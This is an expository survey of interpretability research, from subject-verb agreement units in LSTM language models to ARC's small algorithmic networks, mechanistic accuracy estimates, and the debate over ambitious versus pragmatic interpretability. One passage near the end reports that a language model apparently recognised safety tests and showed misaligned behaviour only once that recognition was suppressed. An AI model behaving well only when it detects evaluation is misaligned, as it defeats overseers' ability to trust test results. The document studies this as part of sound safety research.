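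Agreement is convenient for comparing tasks because the verb in the original text shows the correct number, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The researchers collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, trained on 9 per cent of them and kept 90 per cent for testing, so that the test set would include enough rare constructions.

### Four training tasks

Linzen et al. (2016) trained LSTMs with 50 units on four tasks, including verb inflection, grammaticality judgement and language modelling. For verb inflection, the network received the words before the verb and the verb's singular form. The verb can help identify the subject. If a sentence mentions people from the capital and the verb is "eats", for example, the subject is more likely to be the people than the capital. For grammaticality judgement, the network read whole sentences, half of which had a verb changed to the wrong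 number. The researchers tested the language model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb.

| Training task | Example input | Required output | Errors on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The keys to the cabinet | plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The keys to the cabinet [is/are] | plural | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgement | The keys to the cabinet are here. | grammatical | 2.5% |
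| Language modelling | The keys to the cabinet | the next word | 6.78% |

Low error rates are easy to achieve on this test because most verbs stand close to their subjects. A network trained to predict the verb's number from the nouns alone had an error rate of only 4.2 per cent. The language model had a higher error rate, even though it read every word.

The networks differ more clearly on sentences with attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. For singular subjects, the number prediction network made 0.4 per cent errors with no noun between the subject and verb, 0.7 per cent when the last noun between them was also singular, and 6.5 per cent when it was plural. With four attractors, the network was still correct more than 80 per cent of the time. It had more trouble with relative clauses, especially those without an opening word such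 as "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". In sentences with one attractor, the error rate was 9.9 per cent when the relative clause had an opening word and 25 per cent when it didn't.

Linzen and colleagues also examined individual units in the number prediction network. After "The toys of the boy", the next verb should be plural, but after "The toys that the boy" it should be singular. One unit tracked the grammatical number of "toys" through the first phrase, but in the second it reset at "that" and then tracked the number of "boy". In a longer relative clause, the effect of "that" faded and the network predicted the wrong number.

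The language model was wrong on 32.6 per cent of a sample of sentences with one attractor, and it did worse than chance in the hardest cases. It had the same 50 units as the other networks but had to predict 10,000 words, so the researchers also tested a published language model from Google with two layers of 8,192 units. That model was still wrong on 28.5 per cent of sentences with one attractor. They concluded that language modelling alone does not train an LSTM well enough to learn agreement, and that developers who need accurate agreement should add direct training on grammar.

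A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that a later version of this corpus has about 1.58 million sentences, of which 71,704, or about one in 22, have one to four attractors. If an average sentence has 25 words, and a network that can't handle attractors gives the two verb forms equal probability, then learning to handle them lowers the total loss by one bit every 550 words or so. A good language model of the time still had a loss of nearly 6 bits per word, so the reduction is about 0.03 per cent. For the number prediction network, by contrast, sentences with attractors probably accounted for a fifth or more of all errors.

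### A better language model

Two years later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), which Linzen co-wrote, largely reversed this conclusion. The researchers trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, using 90 million tokens per language. They tried 68 combinations of settings for each language and kept the five models that predicted text best.

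A network might choose "bark" over "barks" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To prevent this, "Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" replaces the content words in each test sentence with random words of the same grammatical form, producing sentences such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Word meanings don't help here, but "finds" still has to agree with "stays".

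| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, LSTM | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Nonsense sentences, LSTM | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Nonsense sentences, LSTM that sees only five tokens | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |

Italian speakers who did the same test scored 94.5 per cent on the original sentences and 88.4 per cent on the nonsense ones, so the LSTM was about 3 points behind. The last row of the table calls for caution, because a network with a window of five tokens came close to the full LSTM in Russian and Hebrew, even though every test sentence had at least three tokens between the two words that should agree. Nearby words are often marked for the same number. In Italian, for instance, an adjective between the two words may have the same ending. The English results are rather imprecise because they depend on only 41 original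 sentences.

The more direct comparison uses the English sentences from Linzen and colleagues. Gulordava and colleagues sampled 2,000 sentences for each of zero, one and two attractors, and added all the suitable ones with three or four. Their language model did far better than Google's and came close to the network trained directly on verb number. They credit careful tuning but say they don't know which differences mattered. Size alone can't explain the advantage over Google's model, which had many more units.

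The first study had therefore drawn a conclusion about the training task from a result that was specific to two language models. The task still mattered, because a network with 50 units learned agreement from number prediction but not from next-word prediction. But a network that is large enough and well trained can learn a rare skill from a broad task.

Gulordava and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word were better at agreement, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 in absolute value. They took this as a sign that grammar is a natural part of predicting text. But if the estimate of 0.03 per cent is roughly right, getting agreement right can't have improved the predictions much. More likely, whatever made a network better in general, such as a larger hidden state, also made it better at agreement.

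### Predicting words or images

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, compared two tasks inside one model, which has two GRUs that read the same image captions using the same word vectors. One GRU predicts the next word at every step. The other reads the whole caption and then outputs a vector that should match the picture.

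To measure how much a word matters, the researchers removed it and compared the final hidden states:

omission score = 1 − cos(h_end(whole sentence), h_end(sentence without the word))

The score is 0 if removing a word does not change the direction of the final state. For a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, the image GRU responded mainly to "baby" and "bed". When the researchers removed "baby", the best-matching picture showed a man lying on a bed.

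Across all captions, the image GRU depended mostly on nouns, then adjectives, and very little on words such as "the" or "of". The word GRU spread its scores more evenly and was relatively more sensitive to prepositions, determiners and some verb forms. The word GRU gave the most weight to the last words, while the image GRU gave extra weight to words at the start, probably because captions such as "two zebras are grazing in tall grass" name the main objects first.

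The omission score suits the image GRU better because that network makes its prediction from its final state. The word GRU has no next word left to predict at the end of the caption, so its final state may have lost information that mattered for earlier predictions.

A second measurement avoids this problem because it uses the hidden states at every word. Kádár and colleagues calculated how much information each unit's value gives about the most recent words and about their grammatical roles, such as subject or object. The word GRU's units gave more information about both than the image GRU's units did, and the difference was much larger for grammatical roles. Individual units were consistent with this result. One in the image GRU responded to phrases about cables and camera parts, while one in the word GRU responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving".

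The two GRUs predict different things, and one gets a training signal at every word while the other gets one only at the end. Either difference could explain some of the results.

### Words, characters and sentiment

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, trained LSTMs with 64 units to predict the next word, the next character or the sentiment of a sentence. They compared next-word prediction with sentiment classification using the same film-review sentences for both.

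They then tried to decode each word's part of speech by training a separate classifier on each network's internal values, as Radford and colleagues later did for sentiment. Part of speech was easy to decode from the word model and fairly easy from the character model, even though the character model had to learn where words begin and end. It was much harder to decode from the sentiment classifier.

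The individual units also differed. The word model had units that responded to determiners or pronouns, and one that responded to prepositions except those that belonged with the preceding verb, such as "over" in "spill over". Qian and colleagues found no strong response to such function words in any of the sentiment classifier's 64 hidden units. Both models had memory units that tracked the length of the text so far.

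This fits the line attractor well, because a network that mostly adds up how positive each word is gains little from distinguishing nouns from verbs. The sentiment network started from word vectors trained on Wikipedia, which very likely contain part of speech, but its hidden state preserved little of that information. However, the study used a small network and dataset, and a simple classifier trained on the hidden state can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

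### Decoding from an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared training tasks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* and also exposed a problem with decoding. They trained LSTMs on language modelling, English-to-German translation, skip-thought (predicting a neighbouring sentence) and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence). They kept the amount and type of text the same across tasks and included an untrained LSTM with random weights.

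From the hidden states, they decoded part of speech and a finer label called a supertag, which says what a word combines with. In "Soon she was running the office", for example, the supertag of "running" shows that it takes an object. There are 45 parts of speech in their data and 1,327 supertags. These are the best accuracies for networks trained on 5 million sentences, in per cent:

| Training task | Part of speech | Supertag | Supertag, with 1% of the labels |
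|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.6 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| Language modelling, forwards only | 94.7 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| No training | 93.8 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Always the word's commonest label | 89.9 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

The claim in the paper's title is based on the first two rows. The two-way language model's lead over the translation model is small, but it held even when the language model was trained on only 1 million sentences and the translation model on 5 million. A two-way model combines one LSTM that reads forwards with another that reads backwards, so it isn't a recurrent language model in the sense used here. The forward-only model is one, and it trails the translation model by 8 points on supertags. This is probably mainly because a forward-only network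 reads "running" before it reaches "the office", whereas the translation network reads each sentence in both directions. The gap therefore mostly reflects how much of the sentence was available to each network, and it can't show which task teaches more grammar.

The untrained network did surprisingly well, scoring 85.4 per cent on supertags. Even a random recurrent update leaves traces of the neighbouring words in the hidden state, and Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of labelled examples, the classifier memorised which combinations of words go with which label. To check, they decoded neighbouring words from the hidden state, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones. When they trained the supertag classifier on only 1 per cent of the labelled sentences, the untrained network's score fell to that of guessing each word's most common label, while the two-way language model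 still reached 83 per cent.

High decoding accuracy can therefore come from the classifier's own learning. Even if training put the information into the hidden state, the network may not use it.

### Two number units

Removing units from the running network avoids both problems. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, did this with the English language model of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. They used agreement only to test the model. They wrote templates such as "the boy near the car greets the guy" and filled them with different words to make 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural.

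They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Two units in the second layer stood out:

| Sentences | Intact model | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the **cars** greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
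| the boys near the **car** greet | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |
| Linzen's Wikipedia sentences | 93.9% | little change | 75.3% |

"Little change" means a fall of less than 10 per cent, and bold type marks the attractors. Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones. Without the relevant unit, the model performs at about chance level when there is an attractor.

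The last row shows that removing unit 988 barely changes the average result on the Wikipedia sentences, which mix many constructions. A researcher who used only natural text would have found one number unit and missed the other.

Neither unit matters for short sentences such as "the boy greets", because other units also store number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. They store the number of the latest noun, whatever its role, so they switch from singular to plural at "cars" in "the boy near the cars". When the intact model chooses the wrong verb, the two long-range units nearly always store the right number, and the researchers suspect that the short-range units outweigh them.

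### One sentence, step by step

An LSTM unit keeps a memory value c_t and passes on o_t · tanh(c_t), where o_t is its output gate. In unit 988, a negative value stands for a singular subject. The following invented numbers show how its gates handle "the boy near the cars":

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | New content | Memory value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.17 |
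| the | 1 | 0 | anything | −1.17 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | anything | −1.17 |

At "boy", the gates clear the old value and let the new one in. They then keep the stored value, and the input gate is shut by the time the network reads "cars", so this attractor can't change what is stored. If the subject had been "boys", the input gate of unit 988 would have stayed shut and unit 776 would have stored the plural.

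In the real units, the input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. The researchers guess that this helps with compounds such as "conservation refugees", where the second noun determines the grammatical number. The smaller network of Linzen and colleagues got this example wrong.

The output gate opens at "cars", just before the verb, so the unit outputs tanh(−1.17), or about −0.82. Its readout weights are negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. If they were −2 for "greets" and 2 for "greet", the unit would add 1.64 to the score for "greets" and subtract 1.64 from the score for "greet", multiplying the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 27. The short-range units, which now hold the plural number of "cars", raise the score for "greet" relative to "greets".

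### The syntax unit

The gates of the number units need a signal for when the subject has arrived and when the verb is due. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that contain information about sentence structure. They decoded syntactic depth, the number of phrases still unfinished at a given word, from the hidden states and explained 85 per cent of its variation. Qian and colleagues had found no strong link between depth and their networks' activity, but they had averaged over all the units instead of weighting each one separately.

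The memory value of unit 1150, one of the most informative units, rises from the subject until the main verb and then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to the number units, 776 and 988, are among the strongest they receive. While unit 1150 is positive, these connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When unit 1150 turns negative at the end, the connections push the gates the other way.

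This account is coherent, but the evidence for unit 1150's role is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Removing it together with the other units that track depth harmed agreement across attractors more than removing random sets of the same size did, though one of the five effects fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers removed each unit on its own, only units 776 and 988 had a clear effect. Unit 1150 therefore probably shares control of the gates' timing with other units.

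The key findings held with other random starting weights and settings, so the circuit is not specific to one network. The unit that reset at "that" in the number prediction network suggests that a narrow training task and a broad one can lead to similar solutions.

### What agreement sentences can and can't reveal

Subject-verb agreement works well as a test because researchers can move the subject and verb further apart and add attractors (nouns that differ in number from the subject) to make simple shortcuts fail. A model that passes must have stored the subject's number somewhere, and researchers can then use ablation to find where.

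A model that always agreed with the first noun would still get every sentence right, because the subject is the first noun in all the templates in which Lakretz and colleagues measured accuracy. They left out relative clauses because these add a second agreement inside the first. Unit 1150's behaviour in relative clauses makes it less likely that the first-noun shortcut is the whole explanation, but they only plotted the unit there and did not test the model's choices. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) studied these nested cases.

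A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the number units usually still encode the subject's correct number. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the model had lost that information.

The test also reveals little about how the model predicts words in general. It compares the probabilities of two forms of one verb but doesn't measure how the model came to give that verb any probability. In the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, neither form was ever the model's top prediction. Of the model's 1,300 units, the explanation of agreement involves three that are well understood and ten that are less well understood. It is one of the best accounts of how a recurrent language model carries out a grammatical task, but it doesn't cover most of what the model does.

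### Agreement research since 2025

Researchers still use these tests, now mostly on transformers. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) studies seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using test sentences including those from both Linzen's and Gulordava's groups. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an asymmetry between singular and plural in three large models, which suggests that the singular may be the default, whereas the LSTM had one unit for the singular and another for the plural.

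The review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) finds that transformers do very well on BLiMP, a large set of pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical in each pair. But *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that language models still struggle with agreement in complicated sentences that people also find difficult, so they may rely on specific patterns rather than a general rule.

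Decoding has also become more careful. The 2026 study that supplied the attractor counts uses those sentences to decode grammatical number from Pythia-410M, a transformer. It also trains a control classifier on labels that depend only on the last word before the verb. If the control is just as accurate, the number classifier's accuracy gives little evidence about the model's grammar.

Two recent studies control the training text, which is relevant to how networks learn rare constructions. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) uses artificial text to test whether words that often occur together help networks and people learn agreement. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) tests LSTMs and transformers, varying how often a chosen symbol or rule appears in an artificial language. Linzen and colleagues tried something similar with real sentences in 2016. When they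 trained the number prediction network only on sentences with a noun between subject and verb, its error rate on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1 to 3.0 per cent.

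## Finding the second-largest number in a list

The account of subject-verb agreement by Lakretz and colleagues covers about a dozen of a network's 1,300 units. A researcher who wants to explain a whole network can choose a smaller one with a simpler task. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check AI systems without relying only on test runs, tried this in January 2026 with *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that perform simple algorithmic tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training sets. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one network with 32 parameters, but it doesn't fully understand one with 432 despite putting a lot of work into it.

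ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, the correct answer is the fourth position. These networks read numbers rather than words, so they are not language models, but they also have a fixed-size state. They need a different kind of memory from a sentiment classifier's running total, because they have to compare each number with earlier ones and remember their positions.

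### The equations

The network starts with a hidden state of zero and reads one number x_t at each step:

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh · h_t + W_hi · x_t)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others alone. After the last of n numbers, a linear readout gives one score per position:

scores = W_oh · h_n

The position with the highest score is the network's answer. There are no gates and no constant terms, so d neurons need d input weights, d² recurrent weights and n·d readout weights. ARC analysed three sizes:

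| Neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

Each number in a list is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. Because this distribution has a known formula, a researcher can in principle work out the model's accuracy from its weights alone. By contrast, researchers have to test a sentiment classifier on examples to find its accuracy, because nobody can write down the distribution of Yelp reviews.

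### Explanations as estimates of accuracy

ARC defines explaining why a network performs well as producing a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, a number deduced from the network's structure without running it on examples. Strictly, the estimate should be of the training loss, but ARC treats accuracy as close enough. For the largest of the three networks, someone who knew only that there were ten possible answers could estimate an accuracy of 10 per cent, which would count as a mechanistic estimate, though a very bad one.

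An estimate based only on a network's weights isn't necessarily mechanistic. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple statistics of each layer's weights predicted a trained network's accuracy. Such a predictor learns from many other networks which statistics tend to go with high accuracy, so it can be right about a network without explaining why that network works.

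ARC judges an estimate mainly by its error for a given amount of computation, compared with random sampling, which means running the network on random lists and counting correct answers. For the 432-parameter network, one list takes about 2,900 multiplications. A hundred lists would typically give an estimate within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy, and ten thousand lists within about 0.2. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it gets equally close with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat here because ten thousand lists need only about 29 million multiplications, which any laptop can do almost instantly.

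One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averages the squared error over many noisy versions. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces the conjecture behind this test, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling, at any budget, given suitable advice about the network.

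The stricter test, surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits. A weight that is positive when it could equally have been negative counts as one bit. Two quantities that agree to one part in 2,048 count as 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2^11. The total includes every such coincidence in the explanation, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given that explanation. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The reasoning seems to be that training can account for only so many coincidences, so an explanation that needs more has probably missed a reason why some of them occur together.

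### The network with ten parameters

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC gives weights that solve this perfectly:

W_hi = [1; −1], W_hh = [−1, 1; 1, −1], W_oh = [1, −1; −1, 1]

where the semicolons separate rows. After the first number x_0, one of the two neurons holds its size and the other holds zero, depending on its sign. After the second number, the first neuron holds x_1 − x_0 if that is positive, and the second holds x_0 − x_1 if that is positive. The readout then gives the first position a score of x_1 − x_0 and the second position the opposite. For the list 2, 5 the scores are 3 and −3, so the answer is the first position, where the 2 is.

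The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less regular weights. ARC first rescales its neurons so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1, which doesn't change any output. It then studies Δ, the score for the second position minus the score for the first. Δ should be positive when x_0 is larger and negative when x_1 is larger.

As long as the same neurons stay above zero, the ReLUs do nothing nonlinear, and Δ has the form

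Δ = a_0 · x_0 − a_1 · x_1

with both coefficients positive. The coefficients change when a neuron switches on or off. If every pair of numbers is a point in a plane, these switches divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin.

In four of the wedges, only one neuron is on at the end, and knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is right. For example, in the wedge where both numbers are positive and x_1 is clearly larger, a_0 is smaller than a_1, so Δ must be negative, which is the correct sign.

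Both neurons are on in the other two wedges, which surround the line where the numbers are equal. The network is exactly right there only if a_0 equals a_1. In the trained network, they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the border between the two answers is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 in total. All directions in the plane are equally likely for normally distributed pairs, so the error rate is 1/2,048 divided by the 2π radians of a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to estimate the rate as accurately as these few calculations do.

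ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value. Comparing the coefficients in the four outer wedges adds 4 bits, and the near-equality in the other two wedges adds 11 bits each. The total is about 40 bits, and almost nothing is left to explain.

ARC says this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC doesn't measure that optimisation separately. The only firm limit it gives is the number of bits needed to store the weights, 320 if each takes 32 bits. So even here, calling the network fully understood is partly a judgement, although it's hard to see what could be missing with only ten parameters.

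Checking the wedges one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The bits of surprise would soon exceed the bits in the weights.

### One more number

Even for the 32-parameter network, which takes only three numbers as input, ARC considers case-checking alone inadequate. Its researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce both the number of calculations and the surprise. Notes by ARC researcher Jacob Hilton give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the accuracy measured by sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

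The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99 per cent accuracy, whereas the trained network gets about one list in 67 wrong. Someone who understood only the hand-built network would know how to solve the task, but not why the trained network fails on those lists.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

With sixteen neurons and ten numbers, ARC changed its approach and looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. With their weights rounded, they follow

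n2 ← n2 + n4

n4 ← ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

where the right-hand sides use the old values. Together they store the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

Three more neurons build on these two:

n6 ← ReLU(n2 − x)

n7 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

n1 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

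For the list at the start of this section, the rounded equations give these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the third row, neuron 7 is at 0.9 because the largest number so far, 1.2, exceeds the latest number, 0.3, by 0.9. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the latest, which is 1.2. The largest remaining number is 0.5, which exceeds 0.3 by 0.2. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the number one step further back.

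ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. The smallest of the ten leave-one-out maxima is therefore the second-largest number in the list. The five neurons supply three of the ten, for the last three positions in the list.

ARC extended the idea by hand to a 22-neuron network that computes all ten, and the network reached 99 per cent accuracy. Some of the remaining errors may come from the zero in the running maximum, which hides the second-largest number if that number is negative. The second-largest number is negative in about 1 per cent of lists of ten.

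### What is still missing

ARC derived the role of nearly a third of the neurons directly from the weights, and it can build a working network on the same principle. This would be an impressive result by the standards of the sentiment and grammar studies. If recovered accuracy measured completeness, the built network's 99 per cent, against the trained network's 95.3, would look like more than a full explanation.

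ARC still calls the explanation incomplete and gives three reasons. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, so no small group of them can be studied separately. The hand-built network doesn't correspond to the trained one, and they can't be matched neuron by neuron because the hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16. Finally, the equations use rounded weights, and the effect of rounding grows in neurons that build on other neurons.

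The rounding matters because a network that followed the principle exactly would make few errors, while the trained network gets nearly one list in twenty wrong. An accuracy estimate of 95.3 per cent has to come from how the network departs from the ideal algorithm, and a description of that algorithm contains almost no information about those departures.

ARC therefore posed a public challenge to find a method that uses this network's weights to estimate its accuracy as closely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The challenge doesn't require a full understanding in the sense of surprise accounting, which ARC considers even harder.

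### Attempts since January 2026

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. Two readers made partial progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One described four neurons, including three of ARC's five, in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest arrived. This description explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the values these neurons receive from the previous state. But the reader had not looked at ten of the neurons and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which it has to report.

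The other reader, Martin Keane, worked on the whole network. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy, whereas removing units one at a time from the agreement network singled out only two of 1,300. Ablation is good for finding the important parts of a large network with spare capacity, but it's much less informative in a network this small, where nearly every neuron is important.

Keane also found that the accuracy rises to 100 per cent if every number except the largest two is set to zero. A ReLU network is exactly linear for a fixed set of active neurons, and Keane found that this set was fairly stable after a large number arrives, so he could combine all the later steps into a single matrix. This resembles the linear approximation that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used for sentiment, but has no approximation error. The matrices behave quite differently depending on whether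 the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

Another commenter replied by asking Keane whether he could use this to estimate accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights rather than observing them. Keane said he was getting close and posted some code, though he wasn't sure it was quite what the challenge required. His simplification leaves only two numbers in the list, and the network makes no mistakes on such lists. The 4.7 per cent of errors that an estimate must predict therefore come from the eight numbers he removed.

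On 31 August, Hilton (2026) presented the same networks in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* and still described matching sampling as "surprisingly difficult to achieve". ARC has meanwhile concentrated on untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, deals with multilayer perceptrons, which pass numbers through a series of layers without recurrence. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates of the average output beat sampling over a very wide range of compute limits, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation.

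ARC then launched a public contest, also on random networks, because good methods for trained ones are difficult "even for tiny models", according to its announcement. The contest has shown that deep random networks are hard too. *Predicting a network without running*, an August account by the participant jamesrahenry, reports that the first phase used 32 layers and that methods based on clever sampling were ahead of purely analytic ones. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard analytic method would have come about fifth.

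### Were the tasks too easy?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers mostly explained easy tasks they had picked themselves. If a researcher chooses a task because its solution is simple, finding that solution in a network is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere. A version of this criticism applies to Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's use of a toy language.

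Casper published two trained networks without revealing the rules used to label their training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, an image classifier. The second was a small transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Casper marked their answer to it as solved, with an asterisk. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn said they had understood how the network assigns its labels but had not found the original rule. They argued that nobody could realistically recover the rule from the network, because the network had never learned it.

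That network was correct on about 97 per cent of pairs it had not seen in training, so a network can evidently do well on a task without computing the function that defines it. The same is true of ARC's largest example. Its target task is to find the second-largest number, but that only approximately describes what the network does, and a researcher who knows the task in advance can easily confuse the task with the network's actual behaviour.

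ARC doesn't answer Casper directly, but its results bear on his objection. ARC chose the task, architecture and inputs to be easy, yet it failed by its own standard on a 432-parameter model. An easy task therefore leads to an easy success only if the standard is also lenient. ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Publishing a fixed network with a numerical target also removes some of the freedom that worried Casper, because anyone who takes up the challenge has to deal with the awkward neurons as well as the neat ones.

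The choice of task still limits what a success would show. Every list has one correct answer, and the inputs follow a simple formula. A method that needs both properties couldn't be applied to next-word prediction, even if it scored well on ARC's networks.

In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series from 2026, the lab trains a small network on a task such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence, and other people try to work out the network's algorithm. The solvers don't choose the task, but unlike Casper's solvers, they are told what it is.

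### Tasks with a practical use

Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind have a different complaint, that complete explanations may not be worth pursuing at all. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. The team now prefers "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that measure progress towards making future AI safe.

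Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a single direction from the model's internal vectors, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They understood very little of the model, and the method was among the simplest of its kind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the same case to explain the change.

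The team also wants ambitious research to be judged by how much it helps on tasks rather than by how closely it approximates a network. It learned this from working on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal vectors into readable parts. During 2024 the team helped lower the autoencoders' approximation error but could not say how useful a lower error was.

This criticism applies less to ARC's standard than one might expect. ARC also measures error, but it uses sampling as a baseline, which makes the error interpretable. If a mechanistic estimate beats sampling, it is the better way to find out how a network behaves. The advantage could be largest for rare events. In random networks, ARC could sometimes estimate an event's probability to within 30 per cent when the event was a hundred times too rare to measure by sampling with similar computation. If this worked on trained networks,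 it would help safety researchers who worry about behaviour that no test will ever trigger.

Nobody needs ARC's 432-parameter network to find the second-largest number in a list, and partial progress on explaining it doesn't help anyone today. The pragmatic argument is strongest on this point, since partial progress on explaining Sonnet 4.5 was immediately useful.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares fully understanding a model to using a proper debugger instead of adding print statements to a program, and he expects full understanding to carry over better to future systems that differ from today's. He admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to use weaker ones. ARC's small networks make it possible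 to show improvement on the same strict measure, because ARC's methods clearly succeed at 10 parameters, roughly break even at 32 and fail at 432.

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal can be reached for models large enough to matter, because a large model absorbs too much detail from the world for a person to hold in mind. ARC's standard partly avoids this problem, because a computer could carry out the estimate without anyone needing to understand all of it. ARC acknowledges that "interpretability" may therefore not be the right word for what it does.

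### Is it a prerequisite for understanding language models?

ARC argues that large language models can easily perform the tasks in its collection, so fully understanding the small networks is "practically a prerequisite" for ambitious work on the large ones. By this reasoning, researchers need to explain how 432 parameters find the second-largest number before they can expect to explain a large model that can do this and many other tasks.

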